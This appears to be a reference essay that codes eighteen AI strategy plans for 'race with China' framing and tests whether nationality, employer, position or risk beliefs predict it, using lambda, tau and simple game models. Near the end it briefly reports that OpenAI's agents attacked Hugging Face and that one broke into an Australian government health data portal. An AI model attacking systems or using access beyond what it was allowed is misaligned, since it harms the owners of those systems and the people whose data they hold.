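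The countries that voted for the panel wanted different things from it. China and Uruguay focused on access, with China's representative asking the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and Uruguay's, speaking for a large group of developing countries, asking for their fair inclusion in governing AI. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, was more concerned with the quality of the science and stressed excellence and independence. Britain shared that concern and wanted the experts to agree on how they would handle disagreements and to publish their procedures. Ukraine also supported the panel but abstained because it objected to one expert, a Russian nominee with links to a state-owned bank.

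The American vote may also partly reflect a wider hostility to the UN. United Nations records show that in 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, which passed by 114 to 1. It also cast the only vote against closer cooperation with the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, which the Assembly backed by 153 to 1, according to the United Nations. Since neither text was about AI, the United States might have opposed the AI panel regardless of its views on a race with China, although the American speech suggests that competition was part of the reason.

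### From governments to individual authors

Knowing which government wrote an AI strategy helps to predict whether it contains a race framing, at least for the United States and China. American officials wrote about AI as a contest with China under several presidents, and the Trump administration also acted on that view at the UN. Chinese officials sought to lead but also offered access, and they voted and signed accordingly. Most other governments focused mainly on building capacity at home.

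Knowing an author's country may not help as much. Inferring something about individuals from their group's average is a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy. Suppose that 60 percent of American AI researchers and 40 percent of Chinese ones believed their own country had to lead. If each government followed the majority of its researchers, the United States would publish a plan to win and China would publish an appeal for cooperation, and a study of official documents would find opposite positions. But anyone who guessed each researcher's opinion from their country would be wrong 40 percent of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss.

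A government usually publishes one strategy at a time, and its officials settle their disagreements before it appears. An analysis of American government documents, however large, would have included neither Scott's article nor Aschenbrenner's essay, which reach nearly opposite conclusions.

None of these studies is an opinion survey. A survey could test individuals directly by asking researchers or members of the public in several countries the same question about racing, slowing down or signing a treaty. The useful comparison would be between the gap across countries and the spread within each one. If support for a treaty were 55 percent in one country and 65 percent in another, for example, there would be a national difference of ten points, but a large minority in both countries would disagree with their compatriots, and nationality would be a weak predictor of any one person's view.

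Such a survey would be hard to do well in the two countries that matter most. Chinese respondents might think a translated question about racing to AGI refers to a different and less alarming technology, because the Chinese term for AGI suggests something closer to general-purpose AI. Some might also give the official answer out of caution, which would make Chinese opinion look more uniform than it is.

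## A count of eighteen plans

Until someone runs such a survey, published plans are the best available evidence of how individual authors see the problem. The count here covers eighteen plans, twelve by private authors and six by governments, and illustrates how to use that evidence. The coding is this reference's own. Because the plans were hand-picked rather than drawn at random, the count can't estimate how common race framings are among all American or foreign plans.

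### The coding question

Each plan is coded yes, no or disputed on whether its text makes one country's or bloc's lead over a rival a condition of a good outcome. A practical test is to imagine that the lead disappears while everything else in the plan goes well. If the author would regard that result as a failure, the answer is yes.

Aschenbrenner passes this test easily. In *Situational Awareness*, he calls a healthy democratic lead "the main—perhaps the only—hope" of getting through the period safely. Amodei's 2024 essay also passes. In a passage quoted by Richard D. North (2025) in *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay*, Amodei wants democracies to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them.

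Tone can mislead a coder. OpenAI's (2025) submission to the White House looks forward to "positive-sum growth", which sounds cooperative. But on the next page the company links "a brighter future for all Americans" to American-led AI prevailing over China's, so the answer for this plan is yes.

The answer for MIRI's draft treaty is no, because Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition whose members would have to stop along with everyone else. A coder could make the opposite mistake here and answer yes, taking the coalition for a bloc trying to stay ahead of everyone else.

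In the table below, words in quotation marks come from the plans and the other evidence is paraphrased. "CCP" is the Chinese Communist Party.

| Plan | Authors' base | Kind of author | Race framing? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | US | Investor | Yes | "If America and her allies fail to win this race, we risk it all" |
| Amodei, 2024 | US | Company | Yes | "democracies need to be able to set the terms" |
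| OpenAI | US | Company | Yes | "American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI" |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | US | Mixed | Disputed | See below |
| Aguirre | US | Nonprofit | No | Countries compete over "which nation superintelligence gets first" |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | US | Nonprofit | No | Any actor building superintelligence "would threaten everyone" |
| *A Narrow Path* | Elsewhere | Nonprofit | No | Wants an internationally coordinated response |
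| Amadori and co-authors | Elsewhere | Mixed | No | Would stop every country, including both superpowers |
| MacAskill and Hadshar | Elsewhere | Researchers | No | Take a jointly owned satellite organisation as their model |
| CERN for AI blueprint | Elsewhere | Think tank | No | Europe doesn't have to overtake anyone |
| Bostrom | Elsewhere | Researcher | No | People around the world could buy shares in AGI |
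| World Internet Conference report | Elsewhere | Mostly researchers | No | Criticises a "zero-sum game mindset" |

"Elsewhere" covers very different places. The World Internet Conference report has one leader in Beijing and one in Cambridge, so it would be hard to place in a count that separated China from Britain. Both leaders are outside the United States, so the report falls under "elsewhere" here.

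### The disputed plan

The plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), *Superintelligence Strategy*, contains evidence for both answers. They write that "A race for AI-enabled dominance endangers all states", because the winner might lose control of its AI and, if it kept control, would threaten its rivals' survival. The mutual threat of sabotage they describe would still work if the American lead disappeared, as long as each side could stop the other. *Against racing to AGI* treats the plan as an alternative to racing, on the grounds that mutual deterrence slows both sides down.

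But Hendrycks and colleagues also say in their introduction that a national security approach should help prevent catastrophic misuse, keep the world stable and "ensure that the broader Western world remains at the forefront". By that standard, a safe and stable world in which the West had fallen behind would be a partial failure.

The better answer is probably no, because the plan centres on the threat of sabotage, which applies to an American project as much as to a Chinese one. A careful reader could still answer yes, so the calculations below use both answers.

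### The government texts

Official texts belong in a separate list because a government speaks for its country by definition. Five of the six have already been mentioned. The sixth is the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, which aims to make Europe a leader in AI.

| Government text | Race framing? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *America's AI Action Plan* | Yes | "a race to achieve global dominance" |
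| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan | No | AI is "an international public good that benefits mankind" |
| EU's *AI Continent Action Plan* | No | Wants European leadership, but doesn't depend on a rival staying behind |
| African Union strategy | No | Wants African funding "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities" |
| BRICS statement | No | Warns of "new forms of technological dependence" |
| New Delhi declaration | No | AI's promise depends on benefits "shared by humanity" |

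Of the five answers of no, the EU plan is the closest call, because wanting to lead and needing to lead can be hard to tell apart. The American Action Plan is the only yes, but while it was in force the United States also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is a no. One race text from one country is too little data to calculate anything from.

### How well affiliation predicts the framing

The table below sorts the twelve private plans by their authors' national affiliation. The first number in each cell applies if the disputed plan has no race framing, and the number in brackets applies if it does.

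| | Race framing | No race framing | Share with a race framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based in the US | 3 (4) | 3 (2) | 50% (67%) |
| Based elsewhere | 0 (0) | 6 (6) | 0% (0%) |

The gap between the shares is large, at 50 or 67 percentage points. Another way to measure the relationship is to ask how much it helps to know where an author works when guessing the framing. The statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal proposed a measure of this in 1954, called lambda:

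λ = (E1 − E2) / E1

E1 is the number of errors someone makes by guessing the most common framing for every plan. E2 is the number they make by guessing the most common framing within each group. Lambda is the share of errors that knowing the group removes. It is 0 when knowing the group removes no errors and 1 when it removes all of them.

If the disputed plan has no race framing, nine of the twelve plans have none, so someone who always guesses "no race" makes three errors (E1 = 3). Someone who knows where each author works can guess "no race" for the six foreign plans and be right every time. The American plans are split three to three, so either guess is wrong for three of them (E2 = 3). Lambda is therefore (3 − 3) / 3 = 0.

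If the disputed plan does have a race framing, always guessing "no race" produces four errors (E1). Someone who knows where each author is based would guess "race" for the American plans and "no race" for the rest, and would make two errors (E2), on Aguirre and MIRI. Lambda is therefore (4 − 2) / 4 = 0.5.

Lambda thus ranges from 0 to 0.5, and the whole range comes from the coding of one plan.

Lambda is zero even though half the American plans and none of the foreign ones have a race framing, because it measures only information that changes the best guess. Learning that an author is American raises the chance of a race framing from 25 to 50 percent, but "race" is still no better a guess than "no race". Lambda would be zero even in a huge sample where 45 percent of American plans and 5 percent of foreign ones had a race framing, because "no race" would be the best guess for both groups.

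Goodman and Kruskal's second measure, tau, is sensitive to such differences. It assumes that people guess at random in proportion to the known shares, so if a quarter of a group's plans are race plans, they guess "race" a quarter of the time. With the disputed plan coded as no, they would make 4.5 errors on average without knowing where the authors are based and 3 if they knew, so tau is one-third. With the plan coded as yes, tau is one-half. Affiliation is therefore informative in this list under either coding, although it doesn't always improve a yes-or-no guess.

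### Kind of author as a predictor

The same calculation works for other predictors, such as whether an author is a company employee or investor rather than a researcher or someone at a nonprofit. Aschenbrenner counts as an investor because he was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on his essay's thesis, as Lawfare reported when the essay came out. Amodei and OpenAI clearly count as company authors.

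Two plans are harder to classify as company or nonprofit. Of the Hendrycks plan's three authors, Wang ran a data company, Schmidt is a technology investor, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Amadori and his co-authors wrote for Conjecture, a company, and ControlAI, a nonprofit. As a first attempt, it is reasonable to count the Hendrycks plan as a company plan, since two of its authors belong on that side, and the Amadori plan as a nonprofit plan, since it proposes a treaty and has no obvious commercial purpose.

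With that division, three of the four company-side plans have race framings, or all four if the disputed plan counts. None of the other eight plans do. Lambda is two-thirds with three race framings and 1 with four. Moving one or both of the mixed teams to the other side changes the result, so the next table gives the full range.

| Predictor | Lambda if the disputed plan is "no" | Lambda if it is "yes" |
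|---|---|---|
| National affiliation | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kind of author | 0.33 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

The kind of author predicts the framing better than affiliation does in seven of the eight combinations of these choices. The two predict it equally well in the remaining combination, where the disputed plan counts as a race plan by researchers and the Amadori plan counts as a company plan.

This doesn't show that working for a company causes race framing. The three clear race plans all come from authors who are both American and on the company side, so the list can't fully separate the two influences. A small comparison is possible among the American plans, where the three by Aschenbrenner, Amodei and OpenAI have race framings and the two by Aguirre and MIRI don't. But the list has no plan by the head of a leading AI company in France or China, so it doesn't show whether such a person would write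 as Amodei does, with a different country in front.

Another risk is choosing categories to fit the answers. Anyone who has read twelve plans can find some feature that the race plans share and the others lack, and that feature will then look like an excellent predictor.

### Which way round the chance goes

All of the race plans on this list are American under either coding, while 50 or 67 percent of the American plans are race plans, depending on the coding. These two percentages are easy to confuse. Someone who read only the race plans would find only American authors and might conclude that Americans generally think this way, but between a third and a half of the American plans are not race plans.

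The second chance also depends on how many plans from each place are on the list. Suppose half of all American plans and a tenth of all foreign plans had a race framing. A sample of 100 of each would contain 50 American race plans and 10 foreign ones, so 83 percent of the race plans would be American. With 1,000 foreign plans instead, 100 would be race plans, and the American share would fall to 33 percent, even though the rate of race framing in each group stayed the same. A researcher who wants to know how well nationality predicts framing needs the first chance and the matching figure for foreign plans.

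### How much the choice of plans matters

Adding or replacing a single plan can change the result as much as recoding one. In *The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argues against Amodei's entente strategy. He calls the contest between the United States and China a "suicide race" that both lose if either finishes it, and thinks each country should ban uncontrollable AI for its own sake. The essay is an American plan without a race framing, and adding it to the list would lower the top of the range for affiliation from 0.5 to 0.25.

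Adding a text from Anthropic to the original twelve would have the opposite effect, raising the range for affiliation to between 0.25 and 0.6. In this piece, on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic contrasts a world where America keeps its advantage in computing power and democracies set the rules with one where America loses it and authoritarian regimes set them. But Amodei runs Anthropic, so his company's views would count twice. Tegmark's essay has a similar problem, because he and Aguirre both co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

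The foreign plans might not be unanimous under a different selection either. Forethought, the Oxford organisation behind the plan by MacAskill and Hadshar, advised middle powers in its newsletter to help the United States and to "leverage the fact that the US needs them to beat China". That is at least arguably a race framing. If the newsletter's advice replaced the MacAskill and Hadshar plan in the count, one foreign plan in six would be a race plan, and the top of the range for affiliation would be 0.4. The American share of race plans would fall from 100 percent to 75 or 80 percent.

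### What a proper study would need

A proper study would first need a sampling rule, so that researchers can't choose plans for being famous or for supporting a thesis. The rule might cover every plan published between two dates that discusses AGI or superintelligence and recommends what governments should do. Each organisation could contribute one text, drawn at random, or several texts that together count as one.

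Researchers would also need a list to sample from. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 public comments received while preparing the AI Action Plan. They came from universities, companies, industry groups, local governments and others, a far broader group than those who write the usual essays. However, according to MITRE, an American research organisation that responded, the plan was to define what was needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". People answering that request had a reason to write about American leadership whether or not they cared about it. A sample from these comments would probably overstate how common race framing is among Americans, unless researchers compared it with texts that the same organisations wrote for other readers.

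The sample should also be large enough to find uncommon views. If two in five foreign plans had a race framing, a random sample of six would still miss all of them about 5 percent of the time, so finding none in even a random sample of six would be weak evidence that such plans are rare. Finding none in a random sample of 60 would, by the same reasoning, make any rate above about 5 percent unlikely.

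Chinese-language texts are essential because the only private Chinese plan on the list is an English report for an international audience. Researchers could search a Chinese database for articles on AGI, superintelligence and loss of control, as Jinghan Zeng did for military writing. Bilingual coders should read the originals, because a translator who chooses "lead" over "advanced level" could make an aim to catch up read like an aim to win a race. Censorship would still limit what the search finds.

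The coders shouldn't know who wrote each text. A coder who expects Americans to frame AI as a race may read an ambiguous passage that way in an American paper but not in a Canadian one. Removing names and employers isn't enough, because a phrase like "American-led AI" reveals the author's nationality. An assistant could replace the countries with letters, so that OpenAI's aim would become "A-led AI prevails over B-led AI". The coder could still see that one side's lead matters but would have to guess which side the author was on. References to Congress, the Communist Party or Brussels would also need replacing.

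At least two people should code every text separately and report how often they agree, after allowing for agreement by chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance would produce. If two coders had agreed on eleven of the twelve private plans and disagreed only about the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, chance alone would have produced about seven agreements, given how often each coder answered yes. Kappa would then be (11 − 7) / (12 − 7) = 0.8, which researchers usually consider good. Yet this one disagreement changes lambda from 0 to 0.5, so a small study should publish its results under both codings even when its coders agree well.

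Finally, researchers should choose the predictors before reading the plans and make sure that the sample can separate their effects. To separate the effect of country from that of employer, they would need enough plans from company staff outside the United States and from nonprofit researchers inside it. A random sample might contain very few executives from countries with hardly any AI companies, so researchers could draw more plans from such groups and give each of those plans less weight when estimating overall shares.

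## Other explanations: national position, employer, audience and beliefs about risk

If a well-designed study found that American authors are much more likely than others to frame AI as a race, the cause could still be their country's lead in AI, their employers or the officials they hope to persuade, rather than nationality itself. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare authors who share a nationality but differ in one of these other respects, or authors of different nationalities who are alike in that respect.

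### Leaders, followers and bystanders

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled a race between AI developers that have no nationality. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working as intended, and otherwise it causes a disaster. The teams' enmity towards each other ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

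Suppose skill also varies between 0 and 1, and nobody knows how skilled any team is. Two teams with maximum enmity each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. Two teams with half the maximum enmity both choose full safety, which eliminates the risk.

When the teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. Against a fully hostile rival, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2. This is a mathematical version of the claim that a lead gives a team time for safety work. But most leads in the model are small, so knowing the gap raises the risk of disaster on average. For two hostile teams, the risk rises from 50 to about 67 percent.

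The teams in this model can race more or less carefully, but they can't agree to stop. The following illustration, which is this reference's own, adds that choice:

Value of racing = (1 − d)(pV − (1 − p)L) − dD

Value of an agreement = (1 − e)sV − eD

Suppose winning is worth 100 (V), a rival's victory is a loss of 50 (L), and a catastrophe is a loss of 200 for everyone (D). An agreement would give each country a third of the value of winning (s) and cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent in a race (d) to 5 percent (e). Countries differ only in p, their chance of being first.

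| Country | Chance of being first | Value of racing | Value of an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.7 | 29.5 | 21.7 |
| Follower | 0.3 | −24.5 | 21.7 |
| Bystander | 0 | −65 | 21.7 |

For the leader, the race itself is worth 70 − 15 = 55. Multiplying this by the 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 49.5, and the risk of catastrophe takes off another 20, leaving 29.5. The leader therefore prefers to race, while the follower and the bystander prefer an agreement, even though all three have the same values and the same beliefs about AI. The inputs are invented, so the illustration shows only that position could produce different framings, not that it does.

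The illustration also suggests what each country would bargain over. A bystander gains from an agreement even with no share of the benefits, because −10 is much better than −65, so it would want an agreement first and a larger share second. European treaty plans concentrate on the agreement, while the African Union and BRICS ask mainly for the share. The leader would change its mind if its share rose above about 42 percent. MacAskill had a similar reason for offering the United States 52 percent of the votes in his international project, although votes aren't the same as benefits.

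Trump has explained China's interest in AI talks by its national position. After meeting Xi in September 2026, he told reporters that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The explanation is plausible, but it applies to him as well, since the country that is ahead has the same kind of reason to dislike limits.

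Comparing the two governments can't show whether position or nationality matters more, because the United States has led the whole time that most of these plans were appearing. A better test would come if China took the lead. If position matters more, Chinese officials should then become less interested in limits and American officials more interested. Position can't explain everything, though, because Aguirre and Aschenbrenner were both writing in the leading country when one rejected the race and the other insisted on winning it.

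### Beliefs about risk

Two people in the leading country can disagree about whether to race because one thinks racing is more dangerous than the other does. In the illustration, if the risk of catastrophe under an agreement stays at 5 percent, the leader prefers an agreement once the risk in a race passes about 13 percent. An American who puts the risk of racing at 10 percent would favor racing, and a colleague who puts it at 15 percent would favor an agreement, even if they shared the same views on everything else, including China.

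But a high estimate of the danger isn't enough to make someone favor an agreement. Someone who thinks an agreement would leave the risk unchanged should conclude that whoever is ahead should race, however high the risk, because the danger is the same either way and racing gives them a better chance of winning. This may help explain why company leaders who warn of catastrophe keep competing. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

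Distrust raises the leader's threshold. If there is a one in ten chance that the rival cheats on the agreement and wins, the threshold rises from 13 to about 16 percent. Without cheating, greater fear of the rival makes an agreement more attractive, the opposite of what Washington usually assumes. If the loss from a Chinese victory were 100 instead of 50, racing would be worth only 16 to the leader, and an agreement would be the better choice because it removes the chance of losing. Yet the Americans who fear China most tend to oppose such agreements. They may doubt that China would keep its word, or think that their own chance of winning is much higher than 70 percent.

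The illustration compares a race with an agreement that both sides join, so it leaves out the possibility that only one side stops. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include this possibility in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the preprint behind the New Indian Express column on Amodei. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and ask how bad a catastrophe must be before each side would rather pause. Each side has two thresholds, one for when its rival pauses and one for when its rival keeps racing. A race is most likely when the two sides are nearly level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide who wins. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing rational in more cases, since neither side can be sure that racing would succeed.

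*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In this model, the winner takes nearly all the benefits, but everyone suffers if the winner's AI causes a catastrophe, so a player who waits gives up the prize and is still exposed to the danger. Greater catastrophic risk therefore increases the number of situations in which rational players deploy AI early even though they expect to lose by it.

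These models differ on what waiting achieves, as do Amodei and MIRI's researchers. To capture this difference, a researcher would need to record both how dangerous each author thought AI was and whether the author thought an agreement could make it safer.

Concern about risk seems to be common even in the leading country. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such a ban, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll had a similar result. Neither poll shows how many Americans would still want to wait if they thought China was continuing development.

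Beliefs about risk may seem to predict framing better than they do, because an author who already supports a race could choose a low estimate of the danger to justify it, and one who wants a treaty could choose a high one. A fair test would measure each author's beliefs separately from the plan, preferably before the author wrote it.

### Employers and money

American companies have repeatedly used the Chinese threat to ask for government contracts and oppose regulation. In 2016, as Transformer points out, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. In 2018, he testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. His nationality had not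 changed since 2016, but his company now faced the threat of regulation at home.

Defence suppliers used the argument about China to sell products. Palantir, which makes software for armed forces, and the data company Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period and that Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The Pentagon had other reasons to buy the software, so the argument about China may not have won them the contracts.

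Opponents of AI laws have also used the argument. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year, the Meta-funded American Edge Project warned that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that had a similar message and raised more than $100 million to support sympathetic candidates.

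Together with the count of eighteen plans, in which the kind of author usually predicted the framing better than affiliation did, this is good evidence that employers matter. But a company's interests explain its recommendations better than they explain its framing. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about selling chips to China, as their businesses would suggest, but each tells Washington that its own policy would keep America ahead.

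Governments have their own reasons to describe AI as a geopolitical contest. He and Heeks find that the idea of an AI cold war comes largely from officials and policy commentators who treat AI as a security matter because the same systems have civilian and military uses. Companies that use this framing may be repeating what officials already believe as much as persuading them of it.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that talk of an AI race weakens regulation in both the United States and China. Officials and companies in each country can say that a safety rule would help the other, and each country's haste then gives its rival another reason to hurry. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". One of his American examples is a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 after supporters warned that America could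 otherwise lose the race, but which never became law.

Abiri argues that giving up regulation fails to protect national security, because a technical lead soon disappears while the missing safeguards leave everyone exposed. By the measure he uses, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can attract investment and encourage innovation. This is less certain, since his examples include environmental standards for cars, and rules for AI might affect companies differently. If he is right about both countries, the race argument is useful to companies and politicians wherever they live, and the nationality of the person making it matters less.

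A company can profit from an argument whether or not it is true, so a contract for Scale AI is not evidence of how close China is to superintelligence. Transformer accepts that some advocates of a race are sincere. People who already fear a Chinese victory may choose to work for companies that are trying to prevent one, in which case the job did not cause the belief.

Critics of the AI race have financial backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also paid for research at CSET and RAND and has close links with Anthropic. Nonprofits that warn of catastrophe depend on donors who worry about it. Most plans come from authors with some interest in the outcome, so that interest alone is not a good reason to dismiss a plan.

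### Audience and selection

Authors often write about rivalry because they think it will persuade the reader. Samm Sacks of New America described the habit to Transformer as an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Someone who wants Congress to fund a safety laboratory might therefore begin their plan with China even if accidents worry them more, so the plan's framing would reflect Congress's priorities as well as the author's.

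Abiri's article shows that an author's affiliation can be a poor guide to the intended audience. He works at Peking University, so under the affiliation rule he is an author based in China. Yet he writes in English, mostly about American politics, and warns that deregulation would give "our adversaries" the tools for information warfare. A coder who saw only that phrase would probably take him for an American. His affiliations with a Yale project and a university in Singapore make a single national label even less useful.

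The best way to measure the effect of audience would be to compare what the same author writes for different readers. For example, a company might tell the White House that it needs data centres to beat China and tell customers in Brazil that it wants everyone to benefit. Nationality and employer could not explain such a difference, because both would be the same in each case.

English-language publishing also affects which plans get compared. Suppose Chinese authors write 100 plans, 40 of which have a race framing, and their institutions translate 30 of the other 60 into English but only two of the race plans. Someone who reads only English would find 32 Chinese plans and conclude that about 6 percent have a race framing, when the true figure is 40 percent. Translation could also make race framing look more common than it is, since American defence analysts have good reason to translate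 the most alarming Chinese texts first.

A Brussels think tank that wants to influence several governments will probably publish in English, while a French ministry writing about French industry may not. The European plans that English-speaking readers know best may therefore be more international in outlook than European plans in general.

### What scientists sign together

AI scientists from rival countries have agreed on warnings that their governments have not. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao set out red lines for AI systems, including copying or improving themselves without human approval and helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Later that year, in Venice, the scientists warned that losing control of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity and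 asked governments to prepare for emergencies together.

These statements describe a shared problem, and people from both sides of the supposed race signed them. Andrew Yao lives in the same country as the defence engineers whose articles Jinghan Zeng studied, but those engineers write mainly about catching up with the American military. Profession may explain the difference, because an engineer who designs weapons has to think about an enemy, while a computer scientist who studies how AI systems fail will see dangers that any country could face.

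The evidence is weaker than it looks because the organisers choose whom to invite. Scientists who think that fears of losing control are exaggerated are less likely to attend, and those who object to a draft can decline to sign it. A fair comparison would put the same questions to randomly chosen AI researchers, military engineers and company executives in each country. Scientific training alone doesn't explain an author's framing either, since Amodei was an AI researcher before he ran a company.

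### Same nationality, new position

An author's nationality rarely changes, so it can't by itself explain a change in their position. Amodei was American both when he wanted to leave agreement with China until last and when he later moved it earlier in his plan. The American government also changed its approach to China in 2026, under the same president.

In the spring, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. By September he was working on an emergency channel with Beijing. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for serious incidents. They didn't make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell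 the other.

The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The American name therefore doesn't mean that the dialogue is specifically about AI that far exceeds human abilities.

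Bessent was more specific in a 10 November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips.

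The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. In the same interview, he called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government had explained how the military agreement would work.

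The audience may explain part of this change. Bessent had reason to stress common purpose before a committee devoted to relations with China and to stress American strength on CNBC. But a channel for reporting incidents changes policy as well as tone, and new evidence about risk is one likely cause. During the summer, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Australia later said that one had broken into a government health data portal. Such incidents make it easier to believe that an AI system could harm another country by accident.

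Trade is another possible cause, since both governments wanted to protect a tariff truce and talks on AI may have been an easy way to show goodwill. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is". Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that in Shenzhen he called the technology almost entirely positive and said that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of it. His government had adopted a measure that fits a shared-problem framing while keeping its race framing.

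What happens to the channel will be better evidence than the speeches. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would first need to require AI companies at home to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other and probably employ technical staff to do it. If they build these systems and keep using them when relations worsen, that would suggest that they take the danger seriously, but bargaining would be the better explanation if the talks stop as soon as the trade truce ends.

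Nationality could still affect how governments respond to the same events. After the summer's incidents, Washington agreed to a channel and tightened its chip restrictions, while Beijing asked for more cooperation and objected to the restrictions. Each country's position in AI could also explain this difference, because the leader has an advantage to protect and the follower wants the restrictions lifted. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, said at a panel discussion reported by VOA that America's lead was real but that China was close enough to think it could catch up, which made cooperation difficult for both.
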